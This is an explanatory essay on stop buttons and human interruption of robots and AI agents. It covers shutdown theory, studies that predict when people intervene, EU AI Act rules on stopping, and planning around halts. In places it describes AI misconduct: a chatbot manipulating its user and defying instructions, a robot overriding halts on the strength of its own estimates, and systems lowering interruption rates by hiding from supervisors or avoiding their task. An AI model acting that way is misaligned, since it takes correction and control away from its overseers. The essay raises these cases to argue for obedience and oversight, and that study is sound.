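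The weak point is the assumption that the robot's model is correct. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that when the model lacked some features the person cared about, the robot was less obedient than it should have been and sometimes did worse than if it had followed every order. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than a fully obedient one. They also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys the first ten orders while checking how often its own estimate would have led it to do the same. If its estimate and the orders disagree too often, the robot concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. For now, the researchers recommend erring on the side of obedience.

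The same weakness affects the calculation for route A. Suppose the brakes have worn and the fault rate is now 30%, but the robot still assumes 10%. When the nurse presses the button, the probability of a fault is really about 49%. Carrying on is worth about −4.7, so the robot should stop, but according to its own figures it should continue. The nurse's button exists partly for faults that the robot has failed to take into account, so it makes little sense to let the robot's estimate of those faults decide whether the button works. (An incorrect estimate of how often the nurse errs would do similar damage.)

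Carey and Everitt add a reason for a robot to obey people that holds even if it infers their wishes correctly today. They describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what she really wants and does the opposite of what she says. She gets the right outcome but has no control, so if she later cares mainly about the chatbot doing as she asks, she has no way to make it obey. They prove that people stay in control through such changes of mind only if the system obeys them and keeps them able to judge when to stop it.

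The better policy is therefore to obey every halt and to prevent mistaken halts before they happen. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1, a button press should raise the robot's estimate of the probability of a fault to 50%. Carrying on is then worth −5 and stopping −4, so the robot should stop even by its own calculation. Reducing false alarms removes most of the conflict between obeying the nurse and serving her well. If the designer can't reduce them enough, the robot should avoid route A.

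This policy doesn't require giving everyone a button. The designer can leave the toddler's car without one, or put the switch to manual driving where a child can't reach it. Either way, the designer decides in advance who supervises the system, and other people can inspect that decision. This is much safer than letting the system judge, during a halt, whether its supervisor deserves to be obeyed.

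### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt set out three conditions that together ensure a system benefits the person. The system is *obedient* if, whenever it is asked to shut down, it does so and any other agents it has set to work shut down too. The person must be vigilant, meaning that she requests every shutdown her information calls for. The system is *cautious* if shutting it down does no harm on average compared with a neutral outcome, to which they assign a value of zero.

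The proof splits the situations the person might observe into two groups. In the first, continuing would be worse than stopping. Because she is vigilant, she requests a shutdown, and because the system is obedient, it stops, so the result is exactly as good as stopping. In the second group, which contains every other situation, the system's actual behaviour is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good as a shutdown in every situation. Caution means that shutdowns are worth at least zero on average, so the system as a whole is also worth at least zero on average.

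On route A, the robot fails the third condition because a halt there is worth −4. It might still be beneficial. If a nurse halts 40% of sound runs, for example, the route is still worth 3.4. But this benefit isn't guaranteed, and if she halted every run, the hospital would be better off without the robot. For the robot that carries the ward's only insulin, caution would mean keeping a second supply on the ward.

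The theorem guarantees very little, however, because a system counts as beneficial if it is no worse than neutral. All three conditions hold even if a vigilant nurse stops every robot in a harmless alcove and no medicine arrives. A limit on false alarms is therefore still necessary.

Caution is also defined as an average, so a robot that is harmless to stop almost everywhere can satisfy the condition and still be dangerous to stop in one narrow passage, which may be where people are most likely to stop it. Requiring a harmless halt at every point on the route would be safer. Carey and Everitt also acknowledge that checking vigilance and caution exactly would require knowing what the person values. If the designer knew that completely, the system would need the person's instructions much less.

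### Making a halt harmless

Abruptly switching off some systems is a poor way to stop them. Carey and Everitt mention one that runs an electricity network, which could be dangerous to switch off suddenly, and one that has passed its work to other agents, so switching it off might achieve nothing. They think a shutdown should ideally end the system's influence on the world and return control to the user responsibly.

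To do this, a designer can start by identifying *safe stopping states*, where the system can stay as long as necessary without doing harm. For the hospital robot, these are the alcoves and the wide stretches of corridor. The robot should always stay close to one and enter a narrow stretch only when it can see that the way through is clear. If every halt ended in an alcove and was worth 0 instead of −4, the button would lower the value of route A by 1.8 instead of 3.6, even with 40% false alarms.

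A robot that rolls on for ten metres to an alcove after a nurse presses the stop button hasn't obeyed her yet. The robot may also have a fault in the brakes or steering it needs to get there. She therefore needs an immediate stop that works at any time, even if the normal button sends the robot to the nearest refuge. That refuge should be close enough that she doesn't think the robot is ignoring her.

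A software agent can make itself safer to stop by putting off steps that are hard to undo. An agent tidying a shared drive, for example, can move unwanted files to a holding folder and delete them only after the user has approved the result. If the user halts it halfway through, some files will be in the wrong place, but none will have been deleted. Carey and Everitt point to training methods that favour small or reversible effects and can be used without knowing exactly what the person values. Such methods would also make an agent safer when nobody is watching it, although they can make it slower or less likely to take necessary irreversible steps.

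A halt also does less damage if the system can resume its work. If the nurse realises that the robot was about to turn and releases it from the alcove, the delivery arrives late but is still worth 8, so a false alarm loses 2 instead of 10. With 90% detection and 40% false alarms, the button now adds 1.8 − 0.72 = 1.08 to the value of the route, even though the nurse makes as many mistakes as before. A person has to decide to release the robot, though, because if it restarted by itself after two minutes, a justified halt would only postpone the accident.

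### Resuming after an interruption

Restarting can be hard because conditions have changed and the system's information may be out of date. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied this in a simulated drone flying through traffic. The drone got only intermittent information about nearby aircraft, so its policy used a *recurrent* neural network, which keeps a running memory of what it has observed. During a takeover, the memory keeps updating, but from manoeuvres the policy didn't choose.

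The researchers ran each flight twice from the same starting conditions, once without interruption and once with a supervisor taking over for one or two seconds. With the standard policy, in 15% of the pairs the interrupted drone collided after the supervisor handed back control, while the uninterrupted one did not collide. In 23%, the interruption turned a successful flight into a failed one. The researchers left out pairs with a collision during the takeover or within 1.5 seconds after it, so these figures mostly exclude crashes that the supervisor caused directly.

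Part of the damage came from the takeover leaving the drone in a different place. To separate this from the effect on memory, the team copied the memory from an interrupted flight into the matching uninterrupted flight at the moment of handback. The position and surroundings stayed the same, but collisions still rose by 4.6%. The altered memory changes the drone's commands, which change what it observes next, and those observations affect its memory again.

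In a test of repeated takeovers, four half-second takeovers caused about 30% of otherwise successful flights to fail, while a single two-second takeover caused 48% to fail. Wiping the memory at handback made collisions more common because it discarded useful information about the traffic.

Three redesigned policies did better. Each received the last command it had proposed and a signal showing whether a supervisor had replaced it. The policies differed in how they combined this with information about the traffic. They reduced the rate of collisions after handback from 15% to between 4% and 6%, a reduction of up to 74%, and performed no worse in uninterrupted flights. The standard policy had also trained with random takeovers, so practice alone doesn't explain the difference.

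In a further test with a human operator, takeovers ruined about 65% of flights under the standard policy and 21% to 25% under the redesigned ones. The test involved only one operator and 40 flights per design, and the main experiments were in two dimensions. When the supervisor took over every time another aircraft came too close, one of the three redesigns was hardly better than the standard policy. The main measures also count flights that takeovers ruined but not those they saved, so they don't show whether the takeovers were worthwhile overall. They do show that a system that is safe to interrupt can still be unsafe to restart.

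Software agents can go wrong in a similar way when the user changes the task. *When Users Change Their Mind* tests this on 165 web tasks, usually with the new message arriving 60% of the way through. In one example, the user changed the starting point while an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university. In the failed run, the agent left the old address in the route planner and reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it replaced the address and recalculated the route before answering.

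When users added a requirement, success within 30 further actions ranged from about 23% for Mistral Large 3 to 55% for Claude Opus 4.5. Both models are about a year old, so current agents may do considerably better. Most successes came within ten actions of the user's message. When an agent succeeded both with and without the interruption, it took a similar number of actions each time, which suggests that it was usually building on its earlier work instead of starting again.

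In only one to five of the 165 tasks, depending on the model, the agent failed after receiving the message but succeeded when uninterrupted. However, the uninterrupted agents never received the extra requirement and were still judged on whether they met it, so most of them failed. The comparison is therefore little help in judging how much an interruption harms performance when it brings no useful information, as when someone halts an agent by mistake and then tells it to carry on. The test also didn't involve actual halts, because the agents received messages and kept working.

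Both studies suggest giving the system an explicit record of the interruption and what changed during it. Before the hospital robot moves again, it should check its position, who is now in the corridor and whether the ward still needs the delivery. A software agent should compare its notes with the actual state of the files or web page, particularly if a person worked on them during the takeover.

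### The stop button in EU law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to let human overseers, where appropriate and proportionate, interrupt a system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A button that only cuts the power may therefore not be enough. What counts as safe depends on the system, so the provider of a hospital robot would have to work out where the robot can stop without blocking a bed.

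These obligations don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products. If a delivery robot counts as high-risk, the later date seems more likely to apply. Article 14 doesn't require a safe restart, so a provider could comply with its rule on stopping and still have the handback problem that Conrad and colleagues found in their drones.

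## Predicting when a person will interrupt

To choose between routes A and B, the robot needs an estimate of how likely the nurse is to stop it on each. The designer can build that estimate from records of earlier runs if they include what people allowed as well as what they stopped.

### What to record

Predicting when people will halt a robot requires knowing how often it visited each place, as well as how often people halted it there. Suppose a robot passed the stairs 300 times and people halted it on 30 of those visits, while it passed the lift 20 times and people halted it on 10. The stairs had more halts in total, but people halted the robot on half of its visits to the lift and only a tenth of its visits to the stairs.

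For each time step of a robot's work, Korkmaz and Bıyık therefore record the situation, the robot's action, the person's action if she took over, and the situation that followed. The entry for the person's action stays empty when nobody steps in, but this is still informative, because someone who was free to take over and didn't presumably found the robot's behaviour good enough.

That presumption can be badly wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automatic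 check, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so the refusal rate for working developers may be higher. Still, a supervisor who does nothing may be tired or looking elsewhere, so the record should include how long she has been watching.

People also step in late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a supervisor who acts only when the robot's error passes a threshold. In this model, a distracted supervisor has a high threshold and reacts only to critical errors, or not at all. If a designer labels the moment of a button press as an interruption and the two seconds before it as approval, the system will learn that the person approved of the movement that alarmed her. Labeling those seconds as uncertain is safer. The length of the delay is still worth keeping as data, because it can show how much error a person tolerates, as *Enhancing Goal Inference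 via Correction Timing* (2026) argues.

Users of software agents raise many of their objections after the agent has finished. In the latest release of *SWE-chat*, users of one coding agent interrupted it in 4.5% of turns, but they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of turns. A model trained only on the interruptions would classify most of the turns that drew these later objections as satisfactory.

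### How MILE models the decision to step in

MILE, Korkmaz and Bıyık's method, assumes that a person steps in when her own action looks better than what she expects of the robot, by more than the effort of intervening. In situation *s*, if she would take action *a* herself, the probability that she steps in is

Φ(Q(s,a) − E[Q(s,a′)] − c)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −1 becomes 16%. The other terms are easiest to see with the household robot that is moving quickly towards a jar. These figures are invented:

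- **Q(s,a)** is the value of what the person would do herself, which is to steer the arm round the jar. Call this 0.
- **E[Q(s,a′)]** is the average value of what she expects the robot to do. If she thinks it is as likely as not to hit the jar, and a broken glass jar is worth −4, the average is −2. Knocking over a plastic jar is worth only −1, so the average is −0.5.
- **c** is the effort of stepping in. Call this 1.

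With the glass jar, the total is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, so she steps in 84% of the time. With the plastic jar, it is −0.5, so she steps in 31% of the time. If she has often watched the robot slow down in time and now puts the chance of a collision at 10%, she steps in 27% of the time with the glass jar. If she still fears a collision but has to cross the kitchen to reach the controls, which raises c to 3, she steps in 16% of the time with the glass jar.

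She might not choose the best action herself, so MILE averages this probability over all the actions she could take, weighting each by the softmax rule.

A stop button makes the formula simpler because the person has only one action, and Q(s,a) is the value of a halt. On route A, a sound run was worth 10 and a halted run −4. In this example, a fall counts as −20, c is 2, and we divide the total by 10 to allow for noise in the nurse's decision. If she thinks there is a 45% chance that the robot will go down the stairs, the formula gives a 40% chance that she halts it. If she has seen it turn before and puts the chance of a fall at 10%, the chance that she halts it is about 10%. The robot drives the same way in both cases, so the plain softmax rule, which uses the actual value of continuing, would predict the same chance of a halt in both.

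### Training the policy and the mental model together

The robot doesn't know Q, but if a person follows the softmax rule, it can calculate the difference in Q between two actions from the difference between the logarithms of her probabilities of choosing them. For example, if she is nine times as likely to steer round the jar as to carry straight on, the value of steering is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2.

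That leaves two unknowns: what a competent person would do, and what she expects the robot to do. MILE uses a neural network for each. The network for what a competent person would do is also the robot's own policy, since the robot is supposed to learn to act as she would. The other network is the mental model. Training goes through a cycle:

1. The robot works while a person watches and takes over whenever she likes.
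2. For each recorded step, the two networks and the formula together give a probability that she steps in.
3. The *intervention loss* measures how far these probabilities are from what she did, and training adjusts both networks to reduce it.
4. The *policy loss* looks only at the steps where she took over. It measures how unlikely her action was under the robot's policy, and it adjusts only the policy.
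5. The robot goes back to work with the new policy.

Suppose the formula gave an 80% chance that a person would step in, but the person let the robot continue. Training can reduce that error by rating the robot's expected action more highly or by changing the estimate of what the person expects the robot to do. The policy loss helps to separate these explanations because a takeover shows what the person would have done. A halt doesn't show this, so a designer with only a stop button has less data and may need to ask people what they expected.

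Korkmaz and Bıyık discard the mental model after training because they want a more skilful robot, but a designer who wants to predict interruptions should keep it.

In simulation, MILE matched or beat the competing methods on a lunar-landing game and three robot-arm tasks, after 15 runs with interventions. But the simulated supervisors stepped in according to MILE's own formula, which gave it an advantage. The team then tested MILE on a real arm that had to put an eight-sided block through the matching hole in a box. The arm couldn't do this at first, but it reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, with a person taking over when needed. The other methods improved little.

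These results measure skill, while only the user study tested MILE's predictions directly. Ten people aged 20 to 28 supervised the same arm and intervened around 30–40% of the time. MILE predicted their interventions better than both a rule that always predicted none and an ordinary neural network trained on the earlier rounds.

Korkmaz and Bıyık set the effort term c and the amount of noise by hand for each task, so c doesn't measure anyone's effort. Its value ranges from 3 in the landing game to 150 for pressing a button. The model also uses only the current situation, whereas people often wait to see whether a robot will recover.

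MILE's most serious limitation for route A is that it assumes the person has an accurate mental model of the robot. Each participant watched three of the robot's runs before starting, which would have helped make this true. The formula can represent a nurse who wrongly expects a fall, but the study doesn't show how well the method would learn her mistake. Her expectations will also shift as she watches more deliveries, which is why some models treat trust as a hidden variable.

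### Twenty people and a web agent

People supervising software step in for more varied reasons than fear of a collision. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) presents CowCorpus, a dataset collected from 20 people who each did 20 tasks with an agent working in their web browser. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and each person chose the other ten. The agent highlighted each action before taking it, and the user could let it proceed, pause it or take over.

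Users often stepped in to correct errors, as when the agent chose a location filter before it had finished searching for the product, or repeated a useless action. Others intervened over preferences they hadn't stated. Someone who asks an agent to buy toothpaste may not think to name a brand until the wrong one appears. Users also helped with things the agent handled badly, such as captchas and drop-down menus. Some stopped it pre-emptively because it had made mistakes on the same task before. These stops are the most likely to be unnecessary, since the agent might have succeeded this time.

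Guo and colleagues measured how often each person intervened, how much of the work they did, how late they stepped in and whether they gave control back. They then sorted the users into four styles:

| Style | When they step in | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | The agent does most tasks from start to finish |
| Takeover | Seldom, usually late | They tend to finish the task themselves |
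| Hands-on | Often, fairly late | They and the agent alternate |
| Collaborative | Selectively, earlier | They consistently hand control back |

The styles are useful descriptions, but the researcher chooses how many groups the sorting method produces, and dividing 20 people into four groups leaves an average of only five in each. A larger sample might divide differently.

A designer should still expect one model to fit some users poorly. Guo and colleagues trained a separate model for each style, and each model generally did best on users of that style. The exception was the takeover group, for whom the hands-on model worked better. The takeover data included only 11 steps with an intervention, which is very little to learn from. For a new user who seldom intervenes, a system may therefore predict better with a model trained on people who intervene more.

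### How to score a predictor

CowCorpus also shows how misleading accuracy can be. Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene, given the history of the task, the current page and the agent's proposed action. Users intervened at 37 of the 251 steps in the test set, so a rule that always predicts "no intervention" is 85.3% accurate but misses every intervention.

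Two other measures help. *Precision* is the share of predicted interventions that happen, and *recall* is the share of actual interventions that the model predicts. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is 0 if the model predicts no interventions correctly and 1 if it makes no mistakes. The counts below follow from the rates that Guo and colleagues report.

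| Predictor | Interventions predicted (of 37) | Needless warnings (of 214) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 |
| Always "yes" | 37 | 214 | 14.7% | 0.257 |
| Gemma 27B, untrained on this task | 34 | 188 | 23.9% | 0.264 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 8 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.302 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 21 | 74 | 64.1% | 0.318 |

The trained Gemma model is as accurate as always predicting "no", and its F1 of 0.302 is only slightly higher than that of always predicting "yes". It misses 29 of the 37 interventions. The paper's headline improvement of 61.4–63.4% is the gain in accuracy over the untrained models, measured in percentage points. For Gemma, most of that gain came from learning to predict "no", because the untrained version predicted an intervention at nearly every step.

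Gemini has the highest F1 even though it had no training on the task, but F1 doesn't settle which model to use. Gemini predicts 13 more interventions than the trained Gemma and gives 79 more warnings in all, about six for each extra one. If a warning only makes the robot slow down for a moment, and slowing down would prevent the halt, that may be a bargain. If each warning makes an agent stop and ask a question, users will probably prefer the model that warns less. (All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may predict better.)

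Guo and colleagues also propose a *Perfect Timing Score*, which rewards a prediction at the exact step where the user intervenes and deducts points for earlier warnings. The deduction grows with the square of the number of steps between the warning and the intervention. By their formula, a correct prediction with no earlier warning scores 1. An earlier warning reduces the score to about 0.94 if it comes one step before the intervention and to about 0.02 if it comes five steps before. The trained Gemma scored 0.303, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.293 without training on the task.

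This measure suits an agent that can pause and ask at the exact moment of doubt, but not the hospital robot, which needs time to change route and can't do so if the prediction arrives as the nurse reaches for the button. The robot's designer should decide how many seconds of notice it needs and count a warning as correct if it comes at least that early, but not so early that it can't be tied to a particular interruption.

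To compare routes, the robot also needs the probability that a person will interrupt, and a yes-or-no prediction discards most of that information. The *log loss* is a common score for probabilities, and MILE uses it in training. If the model gave probability p to what actually happened, the loss is −ln p, which is very large for confident mistakes. On the CowCorpus test set, giving every step the average interruption probability of 14.7% would produce a mean loss of about 0.42. A predictor that can't get below 0.42 has learned nothing useful about when people interrupt, even if its accuracy is high.

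### The live trial

Guo and colleagues used their predictions in a browser agent called PlowPilot. The earlier agent prompted the user to confirm every step, while PlowPilot prompts the user to intervene only when the model predicts that an intervention is likely. Four of the original 20 participants and 12 new people tried it. On average, these 16 rated it 36.8% higher than the original participants had rated the earlier agent. The average response to whether they had finished faster than they would have alone rose from 4.05 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

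The underlying agent was the same, so Guo and colleagues attribute the gain to the predictions. But PlowPilot also asked fewer questions, and people might have liked an agent that asked equally often at random moments just as much. A trial could check this by giving such an agent to a second group. The researchers also didn't assign people to the two agents at random. The 12 newcomers never used the old agent, and the four who returned may have been the keenest. The team pooled newcomers and returners because it found no significant difference between them at a threshold of 0.01, but at the usual 0.05, they differed significantly on two of the six questions.

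Even a perfectly run survey would not measure how many of an agent's errors users catch. A user can be satisfied with an agent that booked the wrong flight because she hasn't noticed the mistake yet. An agent that asks only when it predicts an intervention may also give her fewer chances to notice, and the general model missed nearly four-fifths of the moments when users had stepped in. To find out whether the trial helped, the researchers would have had to count the errors that users caught and missed with each agent.

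### How interruptions change with experience

A predictor that works for a new user may fail for the same person a few months later. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that as users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gain experience, the share of turns they interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%. The share of sessions they run without any manual approval also rises, from roughly 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions.

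Both trends fit Anthropic's view that experienced users switch from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. But Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the product's settings pushed newcomers towards approving each action. People who dislike the agent may also give up before their 750th session, in which case the averages partly compare different people.

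The reasons for interrupting are as important to a predictor as the rate. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. At least 19% had little to do with mistakes: the user had enough help already, wanted to take the next step personally or had changed the requirements. A model that looks only for errors will miss these. (Claude itself sorted the interruptions into categories, so the percentages are approximate.)

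*SWE-chat*, an outside dataset, only partly matches Anthropic's findings. It found interruption rates of 3.5–5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, which is close to Anthropic's figure for newcomers. But Anthropic reported that its agent stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, while *SWE-chat* found the reverse, with the agent asking in only about 3% of turns. *SWE-chat* covers open-source developers who agreed to publish their sessions, so the two groups of users may differ. Either set of rates could be wrong for another product, and is more likely to be wrong for nurses.

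The product has also changed. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in a mode where an automatic check reviews each action so the user doesn't have to. New users who no longer approve every step might interrupt more than the 5% measured in February, or they might watch less. Responses also depend heavily on how the system presents a decision. According to Anthropic, users approved 97% of requests to run a command but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. A predictor therefore needs the type of decision as an input, and designers have to retrain it when the decisions people face change.

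### Predicting the response to new behaviour

Records of how people reacted to a system's past behaviour are only indirect evidence of how they would react to different behaviour. If a robot used to approach the stairs at full speed and now starts slowing down ten metres before them, the earlier records don't directly show whether people would still halt it.

To predict when a person will interrupt a coding agent, *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds a simulated user from a recorded session. A language model extracts what the person wanted, what would satisfy them and what prompted each request. If the person objected to the original agent saving a change to the project too early, the simulated user objects only if the new agent does the same.

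To test whether the simulated users respond to changes in an agent's behaviour, the researchers replayed 89 sessions with two versions of the agent, one instructed to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and the other instructed to avoid them. A good simulation should favour the second version, because it should need less correction to complete the work. The simulation did so in 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half. For the three rival simulators, the figure was between 51% and 56%, not significantly better than chance.

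The simulation was much less reliable on individual replies. Their similarity to the real user's replies averaged 53 out of 100 and fell to 45 when the simulator had to write three in a row. In about half of the replays, the simulated user demanded extra work that the real user never asked for, such as another round of checks. Such a simulator may be good enough to compare two versions of an agent, but it would probably overestimate how often real people complain.

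### Likely stops and justified stops

All of these models predict what people will do, but not whether they will be right to do it. MILE comes closest because it compares the value of two actions, but it gets those values by assuming that the person is an expert who makes occasional random errors. It therefore treats each intervention as evidence that the robot should have acted differently.

*Q-OIL* (2026) studied eight people with experience of remote-controlled robots as they supervised a simulated one that was learning on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled. When the researchers compared each correction with the action the robot would have taken, the person's action was better in only 51.8–69.9% of cases, so at least three corrections in ten were no improvement, even with experienced supervisors. The comparison is between single actions, so some of those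 takeovers may still have helped overall by getting the robot moving again.

A good predictor would learn that the nurse on route A halts 90% of faulty runs and only 40% of sound ones, so it would predict a higher chance of interruption for a faulty run. If the robot chose the route with the lowest predicted chance of interruption, it would be most likely to avoid her when it had a fault, such as failing brakes.

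## Choosing actions when an interruption is likely

Minimising interruptions would be the wrong goal even for a robot that never had a fault, because the route with the fewest halts may be too slow to be worth taking. The robot should instead compare what each route is worth after allowing for the chance that someone stops it. If h is the probability of a halt, which a predictor such as MILE can supply, the expected value of an action is

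(1 − h) × (value if it continues) + h × (value if halted)

and the robot should choose the action with the highest result. This is ordinary planning under uncertainty, with the nurse's decision as one of the uncertain events.

### Comparing the routes

Suppose route A is sound, so any halt there is a false alarm. As before, a finished delivery is worth 10 and a halted one −4, and the nurse halts 40% of runs. Route B, through the main corridor, is slower, so a finished delivery is worth only 7. But a robot halted there leaves room for a bed to pass, so a halted delivery is worth −1, and the nurse halts only 5% of runs.

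The robot could also take route A after truthfully explaining what it is about to do, for example by pausing at the corridor entrance and showing its left turn on a screen. Suppose this adds a time penalty of 1, whether or not anyone then halts the robot, and cuts the chance of a halt to 10%.

| Choice | Value if it continues | Value if halted | h | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | −4 | 0.40 | 4.4 |
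| Route B | 7 | −1 | 0.05 | 6.6 |
| Route A with an explanation | 9 | −5 | 0.10 | 7.6 |

The robot should explain itself and take route A. If it has no way of explaining, it should take route B.

Without an explanation, route A is worth 10 − 14h, which equals route B's 6.6 when h is about 0.24. Above that value, the robot should avoid route A even if the nurse would probably let it pass, because a halt there loses much more than the route gains in speed.

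Each percentage-point reduction in h, the chance of a halt on route A, raises the robot's expected value by 0.14, so an explanation that lowers that value by 1 is worthwhile if it reduces h by more than about seven points. To make route A better than route B, the explanation has to bring h below about 0.17. The same explanation is never worthwhile on route B, because halts there lower the robot's expected value by only 0.4.

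Making halts less damaging can achieve more than preventing them. If the robot always halted in an alcove and a person could release it, a halted delivery on route A would still be worth 8. The route would then be worth 9.2 without any explanation, even though the nurse still stopped 40% of runs.

Taking route B to avoid interruptions also has a downside, because the robot gives up 3 on every delivery that nobody would have stopped on route A. That loss is worth accepting when h is 0.4, but if the staff get used to the robot and h falls to 0.1, route A without an explanation is worth 8.6, which is 2 more than route B. A robot that always takes route B won't detect this change because it collects no new data about route A, so it should occasionally try route A with a delivery that isn't urgent.

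The robot should redo the calculation at each step of a trip. Suppose route A has four stretches and the nurse has a 12% chance of halting the robot in each, which comes to 40% overall. Once the robot has passed two of them, the remaining chance is about 23%, and going on is worth 6.8. Turning back to take route B would be worth less than 6.6 because of the time already lost. The robot should therefore continue, even though route B was the better choice at the start.

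### Allowing for faults

The calculation needs more care when route A may have a fault. In the earlier example, 10% of runs had a fault, and the nurse halted 90% of those and 40% of the sound ones, which came to 45% of all runs. Without a stop button, the average run was worth 7. Putting these figures into the rule gives 0.55 × 7 − 0.45 × 4 = 2.05, but the route is worth 3.4.

The nurse stops most of the faulty runs, so the runs she lets through are better than average, worth about 9.5 each. A robot that values continuing at 7 mistakenly treats her halts as random, and it will undervalue the routes where she is good at spotting faults.

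The rule also rewards any method of lowering h, including hiding from the nurse, so the designer has to restrict which methods the robot may use.

### The trouble with a flat penalty

The −4 for a halt on route A already includes the harm from the blocked corridor and the late medicines. Subtracting a fixed penalty, P, for the same harm every time someone interrupts the robot would count it twice.

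A large enough penalty will change the robot's choice. At P = 20, route B and route A plus an explanation score equally. With any higher penalty, the robot takes route B, although it is worth 1 less before the penalty is counted. If the penalty is above 132, the robot does best by staying in the pharmacy, where nobody interrupts it. If route B is closed and the screen is broken, a penalty of just over 11 is enough to keep the robot in the pharmacy, although an unexplained trip along route A would be worth 4.4 before the penalty.

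A flat penalty also gives the robot no reason to prefer halting in an alcove to halting in the narrowest part of the corridor. The penalty makes sense only for a loss that the halt value doesn't include, such as the nurse's wasted time, and should be no larger than that loss.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a system that avoided interruptions by not doing its job. In a simulated lunar landing, the supervisor intervened when the craft descended too quickly near the ground. A craft trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground.

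Pronovost and colleagues explain this by how informative the interventions are, which they measure by how much task performance can vary among the policies with the fewest interventions. If a supervisor stopped every action that differed from the best one, only the best policy would avoid interruptions, but if she stops only a single bad action, many policies avoid them, and most of those may be useless.

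Their remedy, RIFT, penalizes the system by 1 for each intervention and adds a penalty for departing from its previous policy. If the previous policy at least attempted to land, the new one will too. RIFT improved performance fairly consistently, whether supervisors' interventions were more or less informative. It is useful when nobody can specify the task's value, but it needs a reasonable starting policy. The hospital's designer, however, can assign a value to a delivery directly.

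### When people replace advice with their own decision

A system that gives advice has a similar problem, since people may do something else. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, assume that a person follows each recommendation with probability θ and otherwise does what she would have done before, which they call her baseline policy. What happens is therefore a mixture:

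effective policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × baseline policy

An *adherence-aware MDP* is the problem of finding the recommendations that maximize the value of this mixture. These recommendations can differ from the decisions that would be best if the system made the decisions itself.

The paper's main example has five states, one of which could represent a newly introduced treatment. A doctor chooses between a familiar treatment and the new one. The familiar treatment leads to a good state worth 1 per period from then on. The new one earns an extra 0.1 on the way to the same state, but only if she takes the right next step. She habitually takes a different step, which leads to a bad state worth −1 per period.

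If each period counts half as much as the one before, the familiar treatment is worth 0.5 and the new one, with the right next step, is worth 0.55. A planner that assumes perfect adherence therefore recommends the new one. But if the doctor follows each recommendation 90% of the time, the result is worth 0.455, so she would do better with no advice. The recommendation helps only if she follows it more than 95% of the time. Similarly, Route A saves the robot a little time but takes it where the nurse's usual reaction does a lot of damage.

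Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, in some problems, ignoring partial adherence can make the outcome arbitrarily worse than the baseline. The best adherence-aware advice never does worse than the baseline, and its value never falls as the adherence rate θ rises. When θ is close enough to 1, the ordinary best policy is still the best advice. Adherence also makes no difference to the best advice if decisions don't affect the situations that follow.

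Finding the best advice is no harder than solving an ordinary MDP. For each possible recommendation, the designer weights its consequences by θ and those of the person's usual action by 1 − θ, adds them, and then solves the resulting MDP. In one extension, θ depends on both the situation and the recommendation. That extension gives the planning rule used for routes A and B if h replaces 1 − θ and the person's usual action is to halt the system.

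In two simulations, the loss from assuming that people always follow advice depended on what they did when they ignored it. In the first, a machine wears out in stages, and its operator can repair it or wait. Advice designed for perfect adherence lost up to 13.34% of the achievable return when the operator's habit was always to wait, but at most 4.01% when it was to repair the machine once it broke. In the second, a doctor chose between low, medium and high doses of a drug. The maximum loss was 6.52% if the doctor's usual dose was low, 0.97% if it was medium and almost nothing if it was high. A designer therefore needs to know what people do when they overrule the system, as well as how often they overrule it.

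The model has a serious limitation for designing a stop button because it assumes that the system's model of the world is correct and that people's departures from the system's advice contain no information. Under these assumptions, higher adherence is never worse, provided that the system adjusts its advice. The model therefore leaves out what a nurse could contribute by hearing a grinding brake. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet acknowledge that people and algorithms with different information could complement each other in ways their model doesn't capture. The model is useful for planning around mistaken interruptions, but it isn't evidence that fewer interruptions are generally better.

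### An experiment with warehouse packers

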